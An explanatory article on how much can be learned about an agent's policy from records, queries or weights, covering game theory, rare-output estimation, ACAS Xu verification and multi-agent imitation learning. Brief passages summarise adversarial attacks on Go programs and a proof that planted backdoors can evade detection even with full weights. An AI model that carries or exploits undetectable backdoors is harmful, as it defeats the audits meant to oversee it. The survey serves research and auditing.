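# Query access and white-box access to a policy: what can be learned about an agent's strategy from its actions

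## What it means to query a policy and what it means to inspect it

A policy, or strategy, is the rule that determines how an agent acts based on what it observes. For a chess program, the observation is the board position and the action is a move. For a language model, they are the text so far and the next piece of text. Formally, a policy gives a probability for each action at each observation, or at each history of observations. Anyone who wants to predict an agent, beat it, cooperate with it or check that it is safe needs to know something about its policy, but people have different kinds of access to it. Some have a log of what the agent did, some can put situations to the agent and see how it acts, and some have the table, network weights or source code that produces the actions.

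*Query access* to a policy means being able to give it situations and see the actions it returns, while *white-box access* means being able to inspect the policy itself. The difference matters in game theory, machine learning, computer security and the auditing of AI systems. It is easiest to see in a game small enough that the whole policy fits on a few lines.

### A policy with three rows

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The exact numbers matter less than their order, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) writes as T > R > P > S. Here, that is 5 > 3 > 1 > 0.

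Suppose an agent plays this game round after round with a partner and looks only at what the partner did in the round before. Its policy might be this:

| What the agent observes | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| First round, nothing to see yet | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The partner cooperated last round | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The partner defected last round | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each row adds up to 1, so three numbers describe the agent completely. The learner is the person or program trying to find those numbers. How hard they are to find depends on what the learner can do, as the third row shows most clearly.

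| Access | What the learner has | What it reveals about the third row |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded play | Observations and actions from past games, to which nothing can be added | Something, if a partner happened to defect |
| Interaction | A seat in the game, so that the learner's own moves influence what the agent observes | As much as the learner will pay for by defecting |
| Query access | The agent's action, or its action probabilities, at an observation of the learner's choosing | As much as the number of queries allows |
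| Internal-state access | Sight of what the policy computes while it acts, such as a network's activations or its estimate of who is winning | The row's probabilities, but only when the row comes up |
| White-box access | The table, weights or source code | 0.20, exactly |

White-box access includes query access, because anyone who has a policy can run it. Similarly, in the learning theory paper *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), a white-box learner receives the circuit that generates its examples, so it needs no separate supply of them. Query access includes interaction if the learner knows the rules of the game, because the learner can then simulate whole games. Recorded play is the weakest of the five because the learner cannot ask about anything new. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses AI auditing, lists the ability to test a system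 prospectively as one advantage of even the most basic query access.

Internal-state access does not fit neatly into this order, because an observer may see every activation during a game without controlling which observations arise. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such access helps by training adversaries against fixed opponents in a simulated football game. Some adversaries saw only the pitch, while others also saw, at every time step, the opponent's action probabilities, its estimate of how well it was doing, its network's activations, or all of these. The adversaries that saw activations did as well after 5 million training steps as those that saw only the pitch did after 50 million.

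That paper calls its adversaries "white-box", although they receive activations and outputs and never read the weights. The term "grey-box" is used even less consistently. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) uses it for running a Go program's network on any input without seeing its weights, which is query access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls plain querying black-box and keeps "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals, which includes log-probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and traces of an agent's actions, which is closer to recorded play. A result about "grey-box access" therefore means little without a description of what the learner could do.

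### Variants of query access

Forms of query access differ in how much each query returns. A learner who receives the full action probabilities can fill in the three-row table with three queries, but one who receives only a single action sampled from them has to repeat each observation many times and count the results. If the policy is known to be deterministic, one query per row is enough in either case. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) derives how many sampled outputs a statistical test on language models needs for its error guarantees to match those of a test with the exact probabilities, up to some slack in the thresholds.

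Memory also makes an agent harder to query, because each response can depend on all the earlier queries. For example, an agent might cooperate until its partner defects once, then defect forever. The learner's first trial defection reveals this punishment, but afterwards the agent defects whatever the learner does. To keep experimenting, the learner needs a *reset*, a way to return the agent to its starting state before each query.

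Interfaces also differ in which observations the learner may submit. Some accept any observation, while others accept only those that could arise in play. Lan and colleagues attacked the Go program KataGo by adding two moves to a board, which made the program play badly when it searched only briefly. Wang and colleagues object that this input is unrealistic, because the move history implied that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move. The experiment did find something true about the network, but an opponent restricted to legal play may be unable to bring about that position.

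### How many queries the table takes

Take the version in which each query returns a single sampled action. The learner puts each observation to the agent n times and uses the share of cooperative answers as its estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes lands ε or more away from the true probability:

chance of missing in one row ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

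The table has three rows, and the chance that at least one estimate misses is no greater than the three separate chances added together (the union bound). To have all three within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the learner needs

3 · 2 · exp(−2n · 0.05²) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(120) / 0.005 ≈ 957.5

That makes 958 sampled actions per observation and 2,874 in all. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the count only to 1,280 per observation. Greater precision requires many more samples, because the count is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance. At 95% confidence, estimates accurate to within 0.01 take 23,938 samples per observation.

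A learner who only watches cannot make each row come up equally often. If partners defect so rarely that the third observation arises in 1% of rounds, the learner must watch about 95,800 rounds on average to see it 958 times. If partners never defect, the third row is an *off-path observation*, meaning that it never arises while everyone follows the strategies being observed, but would if someone deviated. Watching then never suffices, because even a million rounds of records fit an agent that forgives every defection exactly as well as one that forgives none.

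### What a missing row costs

Whether the gap matters depends on the learner's goal, which is often to find a *best response*, a strategy that earns the most against a given fixed strategy. Against the agent in the table, in a long game with no known end, a partner who always cooperates earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 per round. One who always defects earns 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and one who alternates earns 2.6, so always cooperating is the best response. If the third row were changed so that the agent cooperated with probability 0.90 after a defection, always defecting would earn 4.6 per round and become the best response, but a learner whose records contain only cooperative partners could not tell the two agents apart.

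A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has just one, in which both players defect, even though both would earn more by cooperating. Against a partner who cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 1 + 4p and cooperating earns 3p, so defecting is better for every p. Repeated play allows other equilibria, many of which depend on punishments that nobody ever has to carry out. Those punishments are in off-path rows, which equilibrium play never reaches, so watching it can be provably insufficient for learning how to play.

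In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the *value* is what a player can guarantee on average against any opponent. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much a best response to it wins beyond that value. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is zero. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each loses an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round to an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability is 0.1. The equilibrium strategy, which chooses each with equal probability, has an exploitability of zero.

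Computing exploitability exactly requires an exact best response, which is feasible only in small games. Wang and colleagues note that Go has roughly 10^172 possible states. In a game that large, any opponent that beats the policy gives a lower bound on its exploitability. Failing to find such an opponent proves very little, because the search may have missed one.

### From tables to networks

The total of 2,874 queries assumed that someone could list the observations. A neural network that reads 100 binary features has 2^100 possible observations, about 10^30, and a learner who queried it once on each, at a billion queries a second, would need some 40 trillion years. The network computes its answers from a far smaller set of numbers, its weights, which all observations share. Knowing that shared structure can help a learner, and for some networks it is even possible to recover the weights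 from queries, but no learner could fill in the table row by row. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues, as one of its main points, that the number of possible inputs forces an evaluator with only query access to rely on hunches about which ones are relevant.

The policy of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, exists both as lookup tables and as neural networks that approximate them. The system chooses one of five advisories based on the previous advisory and six variables describing the encounter with another aircraft. The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a replacement made of 45 neural networks that takes up about 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*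 (2018) reports that the networks did as well as the table in simulation.

However, simulation covers only the encounters that somebody simulates. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed an early version of the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They found the system unsafe even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight. Researchers are still working on representations that are both compact and checkable. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) packs the tables into branching diagrams of yes-or-no decisions and gives a strategy for verifying them.

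Queries remain a good way to learn averages. By the same inequality, 738 random inputs are enough to estimate how often a network takes some action over a given distribution of inputs, to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, whether the network has three possible observations or 10^30. But sampling can miss rare actions. If none of those 738 inputs triggers the action, the learner can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 0.4%. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that once a probability is well below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no occurrences, a result that doesn't distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20.

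### What the weights add

In principle, a learner with the weights can do everything that a learner with only query access can. It can also compute exact action probabilities, even where the public interface returns only sampled actions. It can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would change the output, and use them to search for rare inputs instead of waiting for them to occur. It can also attempt proofs that cover a whole range of inputs at once.

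Wu and Hilton tested the search on transformer language models of one, two and four layers. They picked outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, in most cases too few for plain sampling to produce the output even once. Their more successful methods use gradients to find which inputs make the rare output more likely, then sample from a new distribution q that favours those inputs. Each sampled input x that produces the output is counted with weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. The weights correct for the change of distribution, so the estimate is unbiased. Wu and Hilton found that this clearly beats plain sampling, but it still depends on finding some input that produces the output, and fails if such inputs are too hard to find.

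*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates an MLP's average output without running it on any test inputs. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The algorithm takes the network's weights and a formula for the input distribution, summarises each layer's activations by their means, covariances and higher-order terms of the same kind, and carries this summary forward to the output. For networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. They did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%.

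This is impressive, but the networks were random and untrained. Even on these, some versions did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers, and the good guarantees do not extend to trained networks, the ones people use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which did the work, has since opened a public contest to improve the algorithms. In the announcement, ARC concedes that white-box estimation for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models".

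Researchers have made more progress on proofs, though only for small networks. A ReLU unit, the most common building block, passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so it is either active or inactive. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But n units allow up to 2^n combinations, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper uses the solver that *Reluplex* (2017) introduced, which at first sets the ReLU conditions aside and works on the linear part, then uses the bounds it derives there to show that many units can only be active or only inactive. This method proved various properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. Queries can't give the same assurance unless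 they cover every possible input, because any untested input might be an exception.

Neither query access nor white-box access guarantees finding every hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can find certain hidden behaviours by querying the model, and that for some classes of model even access to the full weights does not help.

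### Holding the weights without understanding them

Reading the three-row table is nearly the same as understanding it, but even a surprisingly small network takes further analysis to understand once its parameters have been read. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of miniature networks released in January 2026, includes a family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one that ARC analyses in detail takes lists of two numbers and has 10 parameters. ARC worked out from those parameters that the network's decision is linear within each of several wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. The network errs only in a thin sliver where two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. The size of the sliver gives an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Calculating the rate this way takes a handful of operations,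 whereas estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

Another network in the family handles lists of ten, has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC put substantial effort into understanding it and found that a few of its 16 hidden units track the largest number so far, or the largest number with one entry left out. Most of the others are too densely connected to separate in this way. ARC could not use what it had learned to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy as good as the one from running it on random lists, and wrote that it would regard such an estimate as a major research breakthrough.

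## Copying equilibrium play from records and from queries

In imitation learning, a program learns to act like an expert from examples of the expert's choices. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, fits a policy to records of those choices. In a game small enough for a table, the copy's probability of taking an action in a given state is the share of times the expert took it there. This can work well for an agent acting alone, but an opponent can steer the game towards states missing from the records, where the copy may be weak. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a game of only three states.

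### A state that equilibrium play avoids

The game has three states, a start, an exit and a duel, and both players always know which one they are in. At the start, only player 2's action matters. It leads either to the exit, where neither player earns anything, or to the duel, where both players pick heads or tails at the same time. The table shows what player 1 wins from player 2 in the duel, with losses as negative numbers. Freihaut and colleagues add a variable bonus, 0.5 in this example, to the payoff when both pick heads.

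| | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks heads | 1.5 | −1 |
| Player 1 picks tails | −1 | 1 |

In equilibrium, player 1 picks heads with probability 4/9. Player 1 then earns an average of 1.5 × 4/9 − 5/9 = 1/9 if player 2 picks heads, and −4/9 + 5/9 = 1/9 if player 2 picks tails. Since player 2 loses 1/9 on average either way, the exit is better. Every recorded game between two equilibrium players therefore goes from the start to the exit. The duel is an off-path observation, so the records don't include what player 1 would do there.

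The learner must fill in the missing row. If the copy always picks heads, player 2 can enter the duel, pick tails and win 1 every time. If the copy always picks tails, player 2 can enter, pick heads and also win 1. If the copy picks each half the time, player 2 can at best break even on average.

The copy cannot rely on that luck with other payoffs. Suppose that only player 1's choice matters in the duel, and that one action gives player 1 a payoff of 0.2 and the other a payoff of −1. The expert knows which action is better, so player 2 still takes the exit, and the records therefore don't show which action is right. Whatever probabilities the copy uses, it picks the right action at most half the time in at least one version of the game. In that version it earns at most 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4 on average, and player 2 gains at least 0.4 by entering the duel.

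Freihaut and colleagues use two versions of their duel, with different bonuses, to prove a limit on methods that learn from records alone. Equilibrium play looks the same in both versions because it never enters the duel. They let the duel repeat for the last H − 1 steps of an H-step game. Any such method falls short by at least (H − 1)/60 on average in one of the versions, even with unlimited records. They measure the shortfall against equilibrium play within the duel, so it includes both winnings that a copy fails to collect and losses that an opponent can inflict.

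### Matching every frequency in the records

The idea goes back to Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. They consider a mediator that recommends an action to each agent, much as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers, and that learns from an expert mediator's past recommendations. Let J_i(σ) be agent i's average total reward when everyone follows the recommendations of policy σ, and J_i(σ, φ) the same agent's reward when it alone departs from them according to some rule φ. Tang and colleagues compare two measures of how well a copy has learned:

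value gap = max over i of [J_i(expert) − J_i(copy)]

regret(σ) = max over i and φ of [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)]

regret gap = regret(copy) − regret(expert)

The value gap is the most that any agent loses if everyone obeys the copy instead of the expert. Regret is the most that any agent could gain by disobeying, and the regret gap is how much larger regret is under the copy than under the expert. With only one agent, the two gaps are equal, because departing from a policy just means following another one.

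With several agents, the value gap between the copy and the expert can be very different from the gap in what an agent could gain by disobeying each of them. Tang and colleagues split an agent's gain from disobeying the copy into three parts. The first is the value gap, and the second is what the agent would have gained by disobeying the expert. The third is the difference between what the disobedient agent earns when the others follow the copy and what it earns when they follow the expert. This third part depends on recommendations in states that are reached only when an agent disobeys.

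Their example is a game for two agents who share all rewards. The expert tells both to play action 1 at the start, which leads to a path with no rewards. If agent 1 plays action 2 instead, the game moves to a side state, where the expert would tell both agents to play action 3. This leaves agent 1 with no way to gain by disobeying. The copy matches the expert except in the side state, where it tells both agents to play action 1. Since obedient agents never reach the side state, the expert and the copy produce every combination of state and actions equally often, and the value gap is zero for any rewards. But under the copy, agent 1 can play action 2 at the start and again in the side state, and so reach a path with a reward of 1 at nearly every step. The regret gap is H − 2, or 98 in a game of 100 steps.

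The expert's recommendations were stable because nobody could gain by ignoring them, and the copy has lost this property. Agent 2 also benefits from this deviation, so the example does not show that a copy harms anyone. But in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as the duel, the same kind of gap can directly lower the copy's payoff.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a similar problem for the players themselves. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but may be wrong about what would happen in situations that play never reaches. The three-state game has such an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 would always pick heads in the duel, but player 2 believes that player 1 would pick heads 4/9 of the time. Player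 2 takes the exit in every game, so never sees anything that contradicts this belief. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 could win 1 by entering the duel and picking tails. Records of these games would look the same as records of games between players in a Nash equilibrium, so records alone do not even establish that the expert is worth copying.

*Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium that takes account of information about payoffs. Such information would also help an imitator, who could use the payoffs in the duel to work out the 4/9 without seeing it played. The imitation results are so negative partly because they assume the learner does not know the rewards.

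### When a good match is good enough

In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) ask when a small copying error implies low exploitability. If the expert visits every state with positive probability, a copy that exactly reproduces the frequency of every state-action pair is the expert's policy, and therefore an equilibrium. Without full coverage, they adapt Tang and colleagues' example to show that the gap can again grow in proportion to the length of the game. Even with full coverage, matching only how often each state occurs is not enough. In one of their games, a copy visits all three states exactly as often as the expert but earns −1 per step, while the expert averages 2/3.

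Real copies are only approximate, which adds a computational problem. Bergerault and colleagues prove that finding the smallest exploitability compatible with a given matching error is PPAD-hard, even for someone who knows all the payoffs. It is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which no fast method is known.

They also identify a favourable case. A *dominant* strategy is one that is best whatever the others do, like defection in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If all n experts play dominant strategies, then

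gain from deviating ≤ 2nε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the average difference between the copy's action probabilities and the expert's in the states that the expert visits, summed over actions and taken for the worst-copied player. The discount factor γ can be read as the chance that the game continues after each step. The bound holds because the expert's dominant strategy is also a best response to the copy, and it tends to keep the game in states that the records cover. With two players and γ = 0.9, ε must still be at most 0.00025 for the bound to limit the gain to 0.1. For experts without dominant strategies, Bergerault and colleagues add a term for how much a player's best response can change when the others' play changes slightly. In some games, a tiny copying error changes the best response completely.

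### How much coverage the records need

Between full coverage and none, the important quantity is how often the records contain the states that a deviation would reach. Freihaut and colleagues express this as a *concentrability coefficient*:

C_max = max of d_h(s) / ρ_h(s)

The denominator ρ_h(s) is the share of recorded games that are in state s at step h. The numerator d_h(s) is the probability of being in state s at step h when one of the experts faces an opponent who plays a best response to some policy. The maximum covers all states, steps and policies, including policies that no expert would use. In the three-state game, player 2 can reach the duel with certainty, so C_max is 1 divided by the share of recorded games that contain the duel. C_max is 100 if that share is 1% and infinite if it is zero.

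The foolish policies matter because the learner might end up with one. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier version of the coefficient that, when applied to the experts alone, counts only states that a best response to an expert would reach. That version is finite in the three-state game because entering the duel against an expert is a mistake. But a finite value for the experts does not guarantee that records are enough, because entering the duel is not a mistake when the opponent is a bad copy.

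The learner's target is a small *Nash gap*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this is the sum of the two copied strategies' exploitabilities. To bring it down to order ε, any method that uses only records needs, in the worst case, a number of recorded games of order

C_max / ε²

The argument again uses two versions of the duel, one with a bonus of 2ε and the other with a bonus of ε. For ε = 0.1, the equilibrium probability of heads is about 0.476 in the first and 0.488 in the second. Telling these probabilities apart takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, the same inverse-square scaling as in the three-row table for the prisoner's dilemma. Each observation of the duel takes C_max recorded games on average, so with C_max = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is of order 10,000 games.

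Behaviour cloning needs at most order C_max²/ε² games, multiplied by factors for the length of the game and the numbers of states and actions. Therefore, no other method that uses only the records can improve on the 1/ε² rate, though one might improve the dependence on coverage.

Knowing how the game moves from state to state does not solve the problem either. In Tang and colleagues' example, a learner with that knowledge could steer back towards states where it had seen the expert play, but the earlier paper by Freihaut and colleagues constructs a game where this is impossible. They show that for any method using only records, there is a game in which the Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the transitions. With γ = 0.99, that is 100. The learner still lacks the expert's actions in the states missing from the records, and a simulator of the game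 cannot supply them.

### Asking the expert

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms for reducing the regret gap. MALICE learns from records and gives more weight to recorded states that a deviation would make more common. It requires the expert to visit every state sometimes, because a state with no data can't be reweighted. BLADES doesn't need this coverage because it queries the expert. It plays out each possible deviation, queries the expert for a recommendation in the states it reaches, and trains the copy on those recommendations.

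Both algorithms loop over every rule an agent could follow for disobeying recommendations. Each rule assigns an action to every combination of state and recommendation, so the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of states. With 72 states and two actions, there are 2^144 rules, or about 10^43. BLADES shows that queries can supply the missing information, but looping over so many rules makes it impractical.

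The earlier paper by Freihaut and colleagues replaces this loop with a search. Their algorithm MURMAIL keeps a current copy of each expert and trains an opponent to reach the states where copy and expert differ most. To measure the difference in a state, it samples two actions from the expert. Whether the two actions match, combined with the copy's probabilities of taking them, gives an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between the expert's and the copy's action probabilities. MURMAIL then adjusts the copy using another action sampled from the expert and repeats the process. The guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, each with a search of order 1/ε⁴ steps, so the total number of queries is of order 1/ε⁸. A related algorithm, MAIL-BRO, needs only on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries, but it assumes that a separate procedure can supply a best response to the current copy.

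MAIL-WARM, from the October 2025 paper by Freihaut and colleagues, first learns how to reach every state and then records what the expert does there, rather than targeting the copy's current errors. To copy player 1, the algorithm plays as player 2 against the expert. For each state and each step, it sets up an artificial task that gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called EULER trains on each task and produces a set of policies for reaching that state. The paper calls this stage a "reward-free warm-up" because it does not use the game's real payoffs.

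MAIL-WARM then pools all these policies, picks one at random for each new game and records the expert's actions. It swaps seats and does the same for the other expert, then applies ordinary behaviour cloning to the two new sets of records. In the three-state game, the warm-up would reveal that one of player 2's actions leads to the duel, and many of the later games would reach the duel.

The new records have a coverage guarantee that equilibrium records lack. If some policy can reach a state with at least a small probability δ, no policy reaches that state more than 2SAH times as often as the pooled policies do, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. This fixed bound replaces the unbounded C_max and equals 24 in the three-state game. Play in states that are harder to reach may still be copied poorly, but a deviating opponent can't reach those states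 often either, so the algorithm can choose δ small enough to keep the error they add within the allowance.

This reduces the number of expert queries from order 1/ε⁸ to order 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, these are 100,000,000 and 100. Neither figure is an actual number of queries, because both leave out large factors:

| | Dependence on ε | At ε = 0.1 | Full rate, without constants and logarithms | Three-state game at ε = 0.1 |
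|---|---|---|---|---|
| MURMAIL | 1/ε⁸ | 10⁸ | H¹²S⁴A⁵/ε⁸ | about 10¹⁵ |
| MAIL-WARM | 1/ε² | 100 | H⁷S³A³/ε² | about 2.8 million |

The last column uses two steps, three states and two actions. Even 2.8 million is far more than anyone would need for so small a game, since a person could enter the duel a few thousand times and count. The formulas are worst-case guarantees, more useful for showing how the amount of data needed grows than for planning an experiment. In general, any interactive method needs at least on the order of 1/ε² sampled actions. Even a game consisting of the duel alone requires that many, because its two versions are so hard to tell apart.

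Freihaut and colleagues also ran the algorithms. In the three-state game, behaviour cloning did worse as the records covered the duel less, and it failed to learn when they left the duel out. The experts-only version of the coefficient stayed the same throughout, so it did not predict the failure. The other experiments used a race on a 3-by-3 grid, where two players who cannot share a square try to reach the same corner first. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and the players' possible positions give 72 states. Freihaut and colleagues computed equilibrium experts and repeated the runs with ten random seeds.

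On the grid, behaviour cloning's exploitability levelled off above zero no matter how much data it received. It levelled off at a lower value when the records came from a mixture of several equilibria, which visited more of the grid. With MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, exploitability kept falling as the number of queries rose, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL. The games are small, so the experiments show that the mechanism works but not that it scales. Queries may not be worth making when the records cover the relevant states well. In the earlier paper's experiments, behaviour cloning could be more efficient than MURMAIL under those conditions.

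### What these queries require

The queries in MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM are weaker than full query access, because the learner can ask the expert only about states it has reached in play. Most of MAIL-WARM is devoted to reaching the states the learner needs to ask about. A learner that could submit any state would skip the warm-up and ask about the duel directly.

The algorithms also need a cooperative expert, who answers as often as the learner asks and keeps playing its equilibrium strategy in the warm-up games while the learner tries out strange opponents. A company copying its own slow but strong program could arrange this. A rival at a poker table has no reason to, and Freihaut and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who answers queries may not be available. They also assume that the expert's action depends only on the current state and step, so that querying the same state and step twice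 gives two independent samples of the same row.

C_max determines whether records are enough without queries, but Freihaut and colleagues note that it is difficult to calculate even for simple grids. Someone with a large set of records and no access to the expert may therefore not know whether the copy is safe.

These guarantees treat every state as a separate row of a table. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which states share known features, so an answer in one state gives information about similar states. Coverage then depends on whether the records contain the relevant features, and the resulting coefficient is at most C_max and can be much smaller. If all states have identical features, the coefficient is 1 even when C_max is infinite. But such features could not represent most games, because they would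 not distinguish the exit from the duel. The features have to be detailed enough to express the expert's policy while still connecting unseen states with seen ones.

When the records do not cover the features either, Viano and colleagues use queries again. The number of queries their interactive algorithm needs depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. A neural-network version clearly outperformed behaviour cloning on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

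## Identifying an opponent with memory in a repeated game

MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM assume that the expert's action depends only on the current state and step. In a repeated game, an opponent's action can depend on everything its partner has done so far. A policy table with one row per history soon becomes unmanageable, since a partner with two moves can produce more than a million histories in 20 rounds. Many such strategies can still be described briefly as a *finite-state machine*, which has a fixed number of states, an action for each state, and a rule that picks the next state based on the current state and the partner's latest move.

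### Two machines that differ in one entry

Two well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma need only two states each. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. *Grim trigger*, the unforgiving strategy from the discussion of resets, defects forever after its partner's first defection.

| Strategy | State | Action | Next state if the partner cooperates | Next state if the partner defects |
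|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |

The strategies differ only in what happens when the partner cooperates in state 2. Below, c and d are the learner's own moves, so dc means defecting and then cooperating. The next table shows how each strategy responds to every sequence of up to two moves.

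| Learner's moves so far | Tit-for-tat's next action | Grim trigger's next action |
|---|---|---|
| none | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| c | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| d | Defect | Defect |
| cc | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| cd | Defect | Defect |
| dc | Cooperate | Defect |
| dd | Defect | Defect |

Of the two-move sequences, only dc (defection, then cooperation) distinguishes the two strategies. Longer sequences help only if they contain a cooperation somewhere after a defection. Records of a partner who always cooperated, or who never cooperated again after first defecting, fit both strategies equally well.

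### A test that ends cooperation

Playing dc against tit-for-tat loses the learner only one point with the payoffs from the three-row example. The learner earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, and cooperation resumes in the third round. Against grim trigger, the learner earns the same 5 and 0, then at most 1 in every later round. Over 100 rounds, the total is at most 103 points, compared with 300 for a learner who never defects.

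The punishment can also prevent a learner from finding out how the opponent behaves in state 1. A more lenient version of the opponent might forgive one defection, but only from a partner who has already cooperated at least twice. A learner who defects in round 1 triggers permanent punishment from both versions and can never find out which one it faced. Cooperating twice and then defecting (ccd) would tell them apart, but if punishment follows, the learner can no longer test whether three rounds of cooperation would have earned forgiveness. A learner with a reset could try each sequence from the start.

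Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He constructed a four-state machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment can always determine which state the machine started in. Either first input sends two starting states with the same output to the same next state, and after that no input can show which of the two the machine started in.

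### Recovering a machine with L*

If the learner can reset the agent, it can recover the machine with L*, an algorithm from Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). L* uses two kinds of query. In an *output query*, which Angluin calls a membership query, the learner resets the agent, plays a chosen sequence of moves and sees what the agent does next. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine, and a teacher either confirms that it always behaves like the agent or supplies a *counterexample*, a sequence after which the two act differently.

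An agent that plays *tit-for-two-tats* defects only if its partner defected in both of the last two rounds. The learner knows that it can play c or d, but not how many states the agent has. It records the agent's actions in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence of the learner's moves, each column for a possible continuation, and each entry is the agent's action after the sequence and then the continuation. The learner treats rows with identical entries as the same state until it finds a continuation after which the agent acts differently.

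The learner starts with the empty sequence and its two extensions, c and d. The agent cooperates after all three, so the learner proposes a one-state machine that always cooperates. The teacher rejects it and gives the counterexample dd, after which the agent defects.

The learner adds rows for d and dd, along with their one-move extensions. The rows for the empty sequence and d still match, because the agent cooperates after both. But if the learner defects once more, the agent cooperates in the first case (after d) and defects in the second (after dd). The two sequences must therefore lead to different states, so the learner adds a column for playing one more d.

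| Moves so far | Next action | Next action after one more d | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 |
| d | Cooperate | Defect | 2 |
| dd | Defect | Defect | 3 |
| c | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 |
| dc | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 |
| ddc | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 |
| ddd | Defect | Defect | 3 |

The top three rows are the states, and the rows for their extensions give the transitions. For example, the row for ddc matches the row for the empty sequence, so cooperating in state 3 leads back to state 1. Every extension's row matches that of a state, and no two states have the same entries, so the learner can propose a complete machine, which the teacher confirms this time.

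The table required the agent's action after 11 different sequences. Since every game also reveals the agent's actions along the way, the four games cd, dcd, ddcd and dddd are enough to fill it in.

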